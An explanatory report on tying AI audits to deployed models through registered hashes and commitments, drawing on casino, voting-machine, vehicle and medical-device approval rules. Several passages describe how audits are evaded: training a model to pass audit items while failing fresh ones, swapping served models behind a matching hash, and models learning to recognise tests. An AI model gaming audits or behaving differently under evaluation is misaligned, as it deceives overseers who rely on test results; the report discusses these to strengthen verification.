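# Tying AI audits to the model that is deployed: registered model identity in regulation and international verification

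## What it means to register a model's identity

Registering a model's identity means recording a value when someone tests or approves an AI model, so that others can later check whether the model in use is the same one. The value is usually a short code computed from the model's files. Proposals to record such codes appear in both domestic AI regulation and plans for international agreements, because in both settings people want to rely on tests they did not run on models they may never see.

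Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and reports that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. In June the public is using a model with the same name, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the developer has retrained it since the audit. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, when an update made the model conspicuously agreeable and the company rolled the change back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the label "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had tested the model the week before could not tell whether the results still held.

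Audits of ordinary software mostly avoid this problem. A firmware audit cites a hash computed from the exact file the auditor examined, and anyone with a copy of the firmware can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, determine how it computes its outputs. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. A product name can refer to different snapshots over time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) records that the name has referred to several underlying models in that time. Users interact with a served system, which consists of the weights and the prompts, filters, tools, settings and software between the weights and the user.

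A model's name is an unreliable identifier, even when the developer publishes the model's files. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a study of how AI platforms record what they run, cites a measurement from the largest public model registry, where about 41% of changes to weights showed up in neither the model's name nor its documentation. The study also found that 7 of 27 agent and model-serving platforms record a digest of the files by default.

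### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. Changing a single bit in one weight will almost certainly change the digest. But the digest doesn't show how much the file has changed, so comparing digests can't distinguish a trivial edit from a complete retraining.

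Collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two files with the same digest, matters most for registration because the developer has a motive to cheat and chooses both files. Without it, the developer could give the auditor a well-behaved model and release a different one with the same digest to the public.

A commitment is a published value that binds its maker to one hidden object, such as a set of weights. In *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, Rotem (2023) compares it to a locked opaque box. Alice locks a value in the box and hands the box to Bob, who cannot see inside. This property is called hiding. Alice can later give Bob the key, but no key she chooses can change what she put in the box, a property called binding. A regulator mainly wants binding, because it stops the developer from switching models after the test, while the developer wants hiding because the weights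 are valuable.

A bare hash is binding, but it hides the contents only if nobody can guess them. If a company registers the bare hash of a "proprietary" model that is really an open-weight model it downloaded, anyone can download the few hundred likely candidates, hash each one and look for a match. A short system prompt is also far easier to guess than a set of weights. Weights that a developer trained in secret are practically impossible to guess, but the hash still lets someone with a stolen copy confirm that it is genuine, and it reveals when two companies have registered the same file.

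The remedy is to mix in a random string. The developer picks a long random r, publishes the hash of the weights and r together, and keeps r secret. To open the commitment, the developer reveals both the weights and r. MIT's *Recitation 6* (2023) explains that without the randomness, someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible message until one fitted. If r and the digest are 256 bits each and an attacker computes 2^80 hashes (about 10^24), then by Rotem's bounds the attacker's chance of telling which of two known models a commitment contains is at most about 2^−176 above one half. A dishonest developer who computes as many hashes has at most about a 2^−96 chance of finding two models that open the same commitment. The bounds assume an ideal random function, which no real hash function is, but the margins are very large.

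An outsider who has the weights can check a bare hash by recomputing it, but also needs r to check a randomised commitment, so somebody has to decide who may hold r. The bare hash is better for open-weight models because their weights are already public.

### A two-terabyte example

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill 2 terabytes. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) lists the file of a real 135-million-parameter model at 269,060,552 bytes, which is also about two bytes per parameter. SHA-256 accepts inputs more than a million times longer than 2 terabytes, and its digest is always 32 bytes, short enough to print on a certificate.

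Checking that digest means reading all 2 terabytes. A 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes to check on an ordinary processor, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), so a 2-terabyte model would take an hour or more at the same rate. An inspector may also want to check part of a model without receiving the rest.

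A hash tree, or Merkle tree, deals with both. The developer splits the file into two million 1-megabyte pieces and hashes each one. The developer then hashes the digests together in pairs, repeats this with the results until one value, the root, remains, and registers the root. Since 2^21 is slightly more than two million, the tree has 21 levels of pairing. To prove that a piece belongs to the registered model, the developer provides the piece and the 21 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, which total 672 bytes. In the procedure *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes, the inspector hashes the piece, combines the result with each neighbouring hash in turn, and accepts if the final value equals the root.

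Spot checks therefore take little work, but they reliably catch only widespread changes. If one piece in a hundred differs from the registered model, a random sample of 300 pieces will include at least one that differs about 95% of the time. The same sample will almost certainly miss a single changed piece out of two million, and being sure of finding it requires checking every piece.

### The procedure

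With these tools, tying a test to a model takes five steps.

1. The developer fixes the weights by stopping training and saving one snapshot.
2. The developer computes a commitment to the snapshot and registers it with whoever keeps the record. This is the reference value.
3. The auditor tests the committed model.
4. The auditor signs the result together with the commitment, so that neither can circulate without the other.
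5. Inspectors, customers or treaty partners check deployed models against the reference value.

Parts of registration are already ordinary engineering. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a format in which a publisher lists every file in a model's package, including weights and configuration, with a hash for each, and digitally signs the whole list. Anyone with the publisher's public key can then confirm where the files came from and that nobody has altered them. The publisher's signature doesn't show that anyone tested the model, so the auditor has to sign too to confirm that.

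The order of commitment and testing matters. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who sees the test questions before committing to a model can train it to pass the audit without performing well on similar examples. They built training data that contained the audit examples with correct labels and surrounded each one with near-copies carrying wrong labels. A model trained on this data in the normal way scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. Every cryptographic check passed because the audited model and the deployed model were the same. They propose that the auditor draw the test data only after receiving the commitment. A late commitment causes a different problem. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing what a provider serves, the provider publishes a hash commitment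 to its reference model at deployment. This binds the provider from then on, but doesn't establish that the same model was used in earlier tests.

Developers rarely want to hand over their weights for testing or checking, and two technologies may let them avoid it. One is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could use one to prove that the model behind a registered commitment scored above some threshold, or that it produced a particular answer. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, needs only one commitment to the weights per model, and each later proof refers back to it.

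A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor that can run code on secret data and sign a statement of what it ran. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE hashes the model's weights once at start-up and signs the hash, which a regulator can compare with the one on record. The regulator has to trust the hardware instead of relying on a mathematical proof, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a TEE gives no protection against a provider who controls the whole signing infrastructure.

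### Where the chain can break

A chain of custody from test to user has three links, and a scheme can secure one well but still rely on trust for another.

The first step is to link the tested model to the registered one. An auditor who holds the files can check this link by hashing them, but one who only sends questions over the internet cannot, so the developer could register one set of weights and answer from another. Much of the cryptography takes this link as given. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for instance, offers a way to check with little computation that an answer came from a committed model, but assumes that the commitment is to the correct weights. Even when all parties are honest, the tested model may not be exactly the registered one. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which runs safety benchmarks inside a TEE, allows for testing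 a quantised copy, whose weights have been rounded to take up less space, while the developer deploys the full model. Anyone relying on the result then has to accept that the copy behaves enough like the full model.

A deployed model may not match the registered one because it was swapped or updated without notice, but harmless changes to how the weights are stored can also cause a mismatch. The common safetensors file format does not preserve the original order of a model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights), as *ZipLLM* (2025) notes, so files containing the same tensors can have different hashes. Converting a Llama-type model to GGUF, another widely downloaded format, reorders some rows of weights, according to *modelDNA* (2026). *TAO* (2025) avoids the tensor-order problem by sorting the tensors by name and writing each in a standard form before hashing, so the identifier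 depends on the numbers and their arrangement within each tensor, not on the file's layout.

Quantisation is harder because it changes the numbers. An inspector could in principle repeat the rounding on the registered weights and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports trying this on an IBM Granite model. Following only the publisher's documentation reproduced 263 of 363 tensors exactly, and following the publisher's full recipe reproduced all 363. A registry that expects quantised deployments should therefore record the full recipe as well, or have the auditor test the quantised version and register that. A similarity score is a weaker substitute. *modelDNA* gives one quantised copy a score of 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. These scores are good evidence that the copy descends from the parent, but they cannot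 show that it would pass the parent's safety test.

Spoczynski and Melara describe systems that check the weights on one processor and then move them to another to run, so someone could also alter the weights in between.

The last link is between the deployed model and the model a given user reaches. A data centre may hold exactly the registered weights and still send some requests to another model. Providers roll out new versions to a fraction of users, run comparison tests and treat regions or account types differently. *From Traceability to Justifiability* found that a team using the hosting platform Vercel can change the rules that decide which model answers without redeploying anything, so the deployment keeps its identifier while the model behind it changes. Inspecting the stored files won't reveal which model answered a user, so users need evidence attached to the answers they receive.

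### Weights, served systems and bound claims

Even if all three links hold and every user reaches the registered weights, the March audit may not describe the June product, because identical weights can be served in different systems. If a separate filter blocked dangerous requests in March and the provider has since removed it, the model will now answer some of them, and its hash will still match. Abraham and Bucknall would call this a silent update, a term they apply to undisclosed changes in filters or routing even when the weights stay the same. One answer is to register more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public, signed list with separate hashes for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them. A mismatch then shows which part has changed, but even correcting a typo in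 a prompt breaks the match.

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize this problem by defining a resolution as a mapping r from identifiers, such as model names, to system configurations. Some identifiers may map to no configuration. An identifier i has referential stability over a context C if r maps i to the same configuration at every observation within C. The context may be a stretch of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a combination of these. A safety claim about i is bound for use in C if i is stable over C and maps to an actual configuration. Otherwise the claim is unbound. It may be true of whatever the auditor tested, but a later party can't reliably determine what that was.

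A sentence such as "This model refuses to help with cyberattacks" can thus be bound for American users in March and unbound for everyone in June. Providers' own identifiers may not help. Ristea and Mavroudis found that even OpenAI's system_fingerprint field, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind each response, was too changeable to serve as an identifier. A hash of the weights is stable by construction, but it identifies only the weights. A claim about refusals usually also concerns the filters and prompts, so a weights hash alone is not enough to bind it.

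Ristea and Mavroudis call a resolution unstable when an identifier leads to "more than one materially different configuration", but their definition leaves open which differences are material. Their list of what a configuration contains runs from the weights to the hardware. Most auditors would want to repeat a test if the provider had replaced the misuse filter, but few would if it had moved to newer chips. A registry needs a written rule for the cases in between.

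## How slot machines and voting machines are checked against approved software

Gambling regulators have long had a written rule about which software changes need approval. They want every slot machine on the floor to run the exact program that a laboratory tested, because a casino gains if a machine pays out slightly less than it should, and a cheat gains if it pays out on cue. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) defines a "control program" as any software that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss. This includes the random number generator, the code that turns random numbers into wins and payouts, the accounting, and the software that checks the other software. Graphics and sound don't count unless players need them to understand the game. A manufacturer needs written approval to change a control program, but not to change the background music.

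US voting equipment goes through a process similar to the one for slot machines. The two are the closest working precedents for registering an AI model, because an inspector can compare the installed software with a digest recorded at approval.

### From the laboratory to the reference value

Private laboratories do most of the testing. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a New Jersey company, publishes GLI-11, a technical standard for gambling machines. Each jurisdiction sets its own rules, but GLI says many use its standards as a starting point. Maine went further and incorporated GLI-11 by reference into its regulations, in the Gambling Control Board's *Slot Machine and Electronic Table Game Standards*.

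A manufacturer sends the laboratory the source code, which engineers can read, and the compiled program, which the machine runs. The laboratory has to establish that the source code produced the program. GLI (2016) described the simplest way to do this in submission requirements that it has since replaced. The laboratory compiles the source code itself and compares checksums of the resulting files with checksums of the manufacturer's files. If they match, the code that the engineers reviewed is the code in the product. Alternatively, GLI's staff can watch the manufacturer compile the code. Some compilers write the date and time into their output, which changes the checksums, so the manufacturer has to supply a way to account for those differences.

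Nevada requires the laboratory to attest that the reviewed source code produced software "materially identical" to the production version it tested. The laboratory's report must also describe the configuration it tested and list the SHA-1 digest of every applicable file as installed, unless the regulator has approved another method. These digests are the reference values. An installer may unpack or rearrange files, so the digest of the installation package might not match any file on the machine. Using digests of the installed files avoids this problem, which AI registries would also face when weights are converted or quantised.

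The manufacturer submits the report to the Nevada Gaming Control Board, which does the technical evaluation and inspection. The laboratory must keep its own records even if it later gives up its registration, so a manufacturer or casino trying to alter a reference value would have to get at copies held by other people. GLI's conclusion about a random number generator applied only to the files identified in the report, and it lapsed if their identification changed, unless GLI examined the reasons. Ristea and Mavroudis call this kind of conclusion a bound claim.

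SHA-1 is a poor choice for a new registry. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Someone who wants to alter an approved program still faces a much harder task, because the altered file has to match an existing digest, which nobody has publicly managed. A dishonest manufacturer could prepare both files, but would first have to get one approved by a laboratory that reads and compiles the source. This would be easier for an AI developer, because nobody can read a set of weights in the same way to look for something planted there.

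### Reading a machine on the casino floor

The first check on a slot machine is automatic. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires a machine to hash its control programs, data and graphics whenever someone restarts it or opens its door, and to block play if anything fails to match. GLI-11 (GLI, 2016) has a similar rule. After a mismatch, the machine must stop, stop accepting money and raise an alarm, and the error can't clear until the software authenticates properly or someone repairs or replaces the storage.

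This catches damaged files and clumsy tampering. It is much weaker against someone who can replace the whole program, because they can replace the check along with it.

GLI-11 therefore also requires a way to check the software from outside. An inspector can do this by removing the storage and reading it on other equipment, by connecting a third party's device to a port on the machine, or by using a third party's application embedded in the game software. The processor and program storage must be in a separately locked compartment with a sensor on its door, which makes it harder to swap the software between inspections without leaving a trace.

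Removing the storage gives the best evidence because the machine's own software takes no part in the reading, but it is slow. *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (Toms, 2023), a white paper from GLI, describes the traditional routine of taking the machine out of service, powering it down, removing the storage and computing the signature on separate equipment. Handling the storage can damage it, and the machine may not restart cleanly.

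He instead recommends the Game Authentication Terminal (GAT), a standard way for an inspector to retrieve a machine's digests with a laptop. The inspector plugs in a cable, starts the hashing, does the same for the other machines in the row, and comes back to collect the results. Nevada now requires machines to support GAT. Missouri's comparable rule, *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192*, requires an inspection port that an inspector can reach without opening the locked logic compartment, and a check that takes no more than 20 minutes.

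With GAT, however, the machine computes and reports its own signatures. To the objection that a hacker could program a machine to return the correct signatures, Toms replies that the hashing code is part of the software that inspectors verified on delivery. That reply is circular if someone may have replaced the software since then. He also notes that regulators can require an external check whenever a machine comes out of service, which is a better safeguard. He tells regulators that GAT is not third-party verification and that it complements the traditional method without replacing it.

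Nevada and Missouri require machines to support HMAC-SHA-1, which mixes a key into the hash. If the inspector chose a new key on every visit, a hacked machine couldn't replay a stored hash. It would need the approved files to compute the correct one, but it could still pass by keeping a hidden copy of them and running something else. Nevada also requires machines to search their rewritable storage for programs that shouldn't be there, but the machine runs that search itself, just as it computes the hash.

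Using new keys also means that an inspector cannot rely on a digest printed on a certificate, because somebody has to compute the expected answer from a copy of the approved files. This is easy for a slot machine, because the laboratory already has its software, but few AI developers would give an inspector a full copy of their weights.

### After a mismatch

A mismatch can occur without cheating, because the installed software may be damaged or may be an older version that the regulator has since withdrawn. Toms recommends that regulators keep a database of what each machine runs so that they can identify the cause. But regulators can act without proving intent. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463.305* (2020) makes anyone who operates an unapproved device, or one with a significant unapproved modification, subject to disciplinary action. The regulator can revoke a device's approval if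 the device doesn't operate as approved, and the revocation stays in force while the manufacturer appeals. A manufacturer that learns that an approved device no longer meets the rules has three business days to report it.

Matching digests are worth little if the laboratory didn't evaluate the software properly. The Nevada Gaming Commission fined GLI in 2018 (Roedel, 2018). According to the complaint, GLI had certified a system for analysing table and slot machine revenue without doing the required independent evaluation, and had worked with the developer to improve parts of it. Comparing installed copies with the certified version would not have revealed this. Under the settlement, regulators could inspect the company three times a year.

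The current regulation bars laboratories from helping to design the products they certify and gives the Board immediate access to their premises at all times. Laboratories also sign their results under penalty of perjury. AI auditors who sign a model's digest would be in the position GLI was in, and someone would have to audit them.

### Trusted builds for voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, certifies voting systems. Participation is voluntary at the federal level, but many states require certification or testing under its programme. Accredited laboratories do the testing, and one of them, SLI Compliance, is a division of GLI.

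Under the EAC's programme manual, the laboratory compiles the certified program itself, in a three-stage process called a "trusted build". It first wipes a computer and installs the tools needed to compile the software. It then loads the source code that it has reviewed and hashed. Finally, it compiles the program, creates the installation media and records digests of the results. Representatives of both the laboratory and the manufacturer must take part, so that neither can secretly substitute a file.

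After certification, the laboratory deposits the source code, build environment, compiled program and their digests in an EAC-approved repository. Investigators can consult these files in a dispute years later, even if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Theft would be a much greater risk with deposited AI weights, because a thief could run the model.

The manufacturer must also supply tools that let election officials confirm that a machine in the field is unmodified. Officials hash the installed files and compare the results with the digests from the trusted build. They can do this when equipment arrives, after repairs or before an election. The self-reporting problem arises here too, so the EAC's 2005 Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) recommended a read-only connection through which officials could read the stored software without relying on the machine's installed programs.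 The connection had to be disabled during voting. VVSG 2.0, which the EAC adopted in 2021, also requires the equipment to verify its integrity cryptographically before the operating system loads.

In October 2021, seven of the 18 ballot scanners in a Williamson County, Tennessee, election printed closing totals that were lower than the number of ballots they had scanned. The EAC's investigation found that an installation error during an upgrade that January had left two outdated configuration files on the county's Dominion system, which looked like a plausible cause. But Dominion's own analysis, sent to the EAC in February 2022, traced the fault to the certified software. If a scanner misread part of a ballot's QR code, it could mark the ballot as provisional and then fail to clear the mark, which left that ballot and every later one out of the closing total. A county whose files all matched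 the certified version could therefore have had the same fault.

Officials in Williamson County still had the paper ballots and could recount them. VVSG 2.0 requires this kind of recovery under the name "software independence", which means that an error or fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the election result. Election authorities hash the software, but they don't rely on the hash to guarantee the result. Most uses of an AI model leave nothing comparable to recount, because a company can log the model's answers but the log doesn't show what the right answers were.

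### A hosted model under the same rules

A casino inspector opens the same machine that the player uses, whereas a hosted AI model runs on the provider's servers. The nearest gambling equivalent is a game that runs partly on a server, and Nevada's rules for these games look more like something an AI regulator could copy. The server must check all its control programs at least once every 24 hours and on request, block any that fail, and keep the results for 90 days. No employee can obtain administrator access alone. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, has a similar rule for charitable gaming systems. Its *Verification of Critical Game Software* requires authentication before startup, at regular intervals, and whenever the operator or the regulator requests it.

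An AI provider could manage a daily check of this kind. Hashing a 2-terabyte model would take longer than Missouri's 20-minute limit but could easily finish overnight. However, checking the stored weights would not verify that users' answers come from those weights. Nevada requires a gambling server to authenticate each control program before sending it to a machine, and the machine to authenticate it again before using it. It also requires the core servers for online gambling to be in the state unless the regulator permits otherwise, so inspectors can visit them. A large AI provider, by contrast, may run many copies of a model in several countries.

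The bigger difference is that a laboratory can rebuild a slot machine's program from source code but can't do the same for an AI model. Repeating a large training run would be extremely expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations would usually produce different weights. An auditor can therefore hash the finished weights but can't rebuild them to confirm that they came from the data and training code the developer disclosed.

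A slot machine's behaviour is also much easier to describe than an AI model's. Nevada requires a theoretical payout of at least 75% that the manufacturer can demonstrate mathematically. Engineers can calculate the payout odds from the program, so a matching digest means that a fairly complete description of those odds applies to the machine on the casino floor. For an AI model, a matching digest means that the auditor's test results apply to the deployed model, but nobody can derive from the weights how it will respond to questions the auditor didn't ask.

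Gambling regulators also check how a machine behaves when its payout depends partly on the player's skill. Nevada requires such machines to compare their actual payout with the theoretical one every 10,000 games, and to lock up after three consecutive gaps of more than 4%. An AI regulator could similarly repeat part of an audit on the live service, though it would need test questions that the provider couldn't recognise and treat specially.

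Nevada's approval process is also suited to software that changes slowly. The regulator can order a field test of up to 180 days, during which the manufacturer can't modify the machine without written approval. In 2024 the Board issued guidelines to speed up its evaluations (Vixio, *Nevada Issues New Guidelines For Gaming Technology Approvals*, 2024), but manufacturers still have to get approval first. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would have needed permission for the GPT-4o update that made the model so agreeable. That update lasted four days, which would barely have been enough time to apply.

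Two of Nevada's exceptions would still be useful for AI. Replacing one component with another that is already approved doesn't count as a modification. Under the same rule, an AI developer could return to an earlier approved snapshot without waiting. In an emergency, the regulator can orally approve a fix needed to prevent cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer has 15 days to submit a written request. A similar rule would let a developer quickly fix a serious security flaw in a model.

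The control-program rule is harder to apply to AI. A slot machine's designers can keep the artwork and sound separate from the code that decides who wins, so the regulator can safely ignore changes to them. An AI model's tone and refusals come from the same weights. The GPT-4o update might have looked cosmetic, but the change in tone was the fault. System prompts raise the same difficulty, because a line meant to make a model friendlier may also make it more willing to help with something dangerous. A re-approval rule for AI would probably have to cover every change to the weights and exempt prompt changes only after some testing.

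These checks depend on the regulator's power over the companies. In Nevada, only a licensed manufacturer can apply for approval of a new gambling machine. The Nevada Gaming Control Board can inspect every device and charges manufacturers for the work, according to its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). A casino that runs unapproved software risks losing the licence it needs to operate, so it has a strong reason to cooperate even if inspectors visit rarely. Most companies that serve AI models hold no comparable licence, so a regulator who found a mismatch would need some other power to make them take the model offline.

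## How vehicles and medical devices keep approval through software updates

Updates to slot machines can usually wait, but a carmaker that finds a braking fault, or the maker of a hospital monitor that raises too many false alarms, has to change software that people already depend on. Like gambling regulators, regulators of cars and medical devices tie approval to an identified version, but they also let manufacturers make some updates without returning for approval. They therefore need re-approval triggers, which are rules about which changes to an approved product require a new assessment. The triggers have to be sensitive enough that updates don't gradually turn the product into something the regulator never assessed, but not so sensitive that they delay urgent fixes.

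### An approval number for a car's software

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority tests an example of a new vehicle and approves the type. The manufacturer can then sell any number of vehicles that match it. Separate United Nations regulations cover the steering, the brakes and other systems. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers changes to these systems' software and took effect in January 2021.

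The regulation introduced the RX software identification number (RXSWIN), where X stands for the number of the regulation that governs the system. *Software Update Management Systems*, a guide by the certification company UL Solutions, gives the example of steering, which Regulation 79 covers. A manufacturer would start the number for its steering software with "RX79" and add its own number for the version. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port and look up whether the software has approval.

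The manufacturer assigns an RXSWIN rather than computing it from the software, so on its own the number is a label, much like an AI model's name. But the manufacturer must keep a register that authorities can audit, listing the software versions behind each RXSWIN and "integrity validation data" such as hashes. Anyone who doubts the label can, in principle, compare the installed files with the register. The manufacturer must also protect the number in the car against tampering.

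Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects an approved system. It considers whether the approval documents would need to change, whether the old test results would still cover the updated vehicle, and whether the update adds or alters functions relevant to the approval. Changing how strongly the steering assistance turns the wheel would probably affect the approval, while changing the colours of the navigation map wouldn't. If an update does affect the approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend it or grant a new one, and the RXSWIN must change.

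The RXSWIN can stay the same if an update doesn't affect the approval, so two cars with the same number may run slightly different code. This rule treats a difference between configurations as material only if it affects the approval, which is one answer to the question of materiality that Ristea and Mavroudis left open. UL Solutions recommends the stricter practice of assigning a new number to every software version.

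The manufacturer makes the first judgement about its own update. Authorities compensate for this weakness by examining how it makes such judgements. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software vendor itemis, a manufacturer can't get type approval without an audited update management system, and it must be able to prove at any time which version runs on which vehicle type. The system's certificate lasts at most three years. If an update fails partway through, the vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state.

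Regulators are still working out how widely to use RXSWINs. According to a working document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, an amended version of the regulation would require an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when updating cars already on the road, unless it plans no updates for that system. In spring 2026, the working group was still discussing how to apply RXSWINs across the other UN regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

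### A checksum that engine computers report

Emissions inspectors use an identifier that depends on the software's contents. An engine computer reports a calibration identifier (Cal ID), which is the manufacturer's name for the program, and a calibration verification number (CVN), which the computer calculates from the program. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications* explains that the two together uniquely identify the installed software. The calibration includes tables of settings, such as how much fuel to inject at a given engine speed, and owners who want more power often alter these.

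At a California emissions inspection, known as a Smog Check, the station's equipment reads the Cal ID and CVN through the car's diagnostic port. If the Cal ID is familiar but the CVN doesn't match it, the car is running a modified program under the original ID. Since July 2021, a car has failed the inspection if its software is neither the manufacturer's nor a modification that the California Air Resources Board (CARB) has approved.

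Manufacturers supply the reference values. CARB's *OBD Resources* page for makers of on-board diagnostic systems includes a template for listing Cal IDs and CVNs, along with forms for changes to cars in production or already sold. Under federal emissions rules, a manufacturer can often change a car in production as soon as it notifies the regulator, which lets fixes go out quickly. In return, it agrees to recall the cars at its own expense if the regulator finds that they don't meet the standard.

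A CVN is much weaker than the hashes in a model registry. It is usually 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. Engine computers also report their own CVNs, just as slot machines report their own signatures, so a skilled tuner could fake one. CVNs are still useful because most people who modify their engines aren't that careful, and the check costs almost nothing.

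### Volkswagen's approved software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on diesel emissions tests. Software in about 480,000 of its US cars recognised laboratory tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test, but on the road it switched to settings that let the cars emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

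Volkswagen had certified the cars with this software installed. The company had hidden what the software did, but nobody had changed it after approval. An inspector who compared a car's CVN, or even a SHA-256 hash of every file, with the certified version would have found a match.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting portable analysers in three diesel cars and driving them in ordinary traffic. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen responded by recalling cars to update their software, but CARB tested recalled cars and found they still emitted too much. In its 2017 plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that an update it had described to regulators as an improvement also used the steering angle to detect tests more easily. A version register would have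 recorded that update accurately but would not have shown its purpose.

Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. The EPA told manufacturers that it would test cars under additional driving conditions, and the EU began requiring emissions tests on real roads in 2017. An AI auditor has the same problem if a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and may have less chance of finding the cause. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote test detection into the code, where an expert could find it, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, which leaves no line of code containing the rule.

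### Which device changes go back to the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices before sale. Most devices of moderate risk go through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA calls a successful 510(k) a clearance. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence, and new kinds of lower-risk device go through a separate route called De Novo.

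A cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if its intended use changes in a major way. Manufacturers and regulators have long disagreed about what counts as significant. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which FDA still lists as final guidance, turns the test into four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If it affects nothing else, the manufacturer probably doesn't need a new submission.
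2. Does it only return the software to the specification that FDA last cleared? Again, probably no submission.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or make a new safeguard necessary to prevent such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably does need one.
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the device's intended use? If so, it probably needs one too.

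The manufacturer answers these questions itself. If it decides that it doesn't need to submit anything, it documents why, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the records. Since February 2026, these duties have come under a revised quality regulation based on the international standard ISO 13485, which FDA considers substantially similar to the old rules.

Three details would be useful in a rule for AI models. A change that improves a device can require a new submission as easily as one that makes it worse, because the regulator hasn't seen evidence for the improved device either. If the manufacturer's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer still needs to submit even when the device passes routine tests. FDA recommends judging some software risks by the severity of the harm alone, because software failures tend to be systematic and their probability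 can't be estimated with ordinary statistics.

FDA also tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the last one FDA cleared, even if they have released others since. Suppose a monitor sounds its alarm within 5 seconds, and each of six updates adds half a second. No single update looks important, but after the sixth the alarm can take up to 8 seconds. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, it might never notice that the total change was enough to need a new review. An AI registry could prevent the same kind of drift by comparing every later update with the audited snapshot.

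Other parts of the guidance apply less well to AI models. FDA advises that a change is less likely to have unintended effects if the developers built the software in well-separated modules. An AI model's weights have few such boundaries, so by FDA's reasoning, small changes to weights need more caution than small changes to ordinary code.

### Approving a set of changes in advance

These rules fit badly with AI devices that improve by retraining, because a manufacturer would probably need a new submission each time it retrained a model to make it significantly more accurate. In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

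FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same title and basic structure. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and sets out a protocol for each, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. The August edition includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

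In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. The approved plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's level.

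FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original device's sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. If the retrained model catches 89.5% of 3,000 emergencies in a test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.4% to 90.6%, which is above the 88% floor. If false alarms have also fallen enough, the manufacturer can update the label, tell users, record the change and release the new model. With only 1,000 emergencies, the interval would start at about 87.6%, and the model would fail the test. The margin is measured from the original device rather than the previous version, because otherwise ten updates could each lose 2 points and leave a monitor that misses 30% of emergencies.

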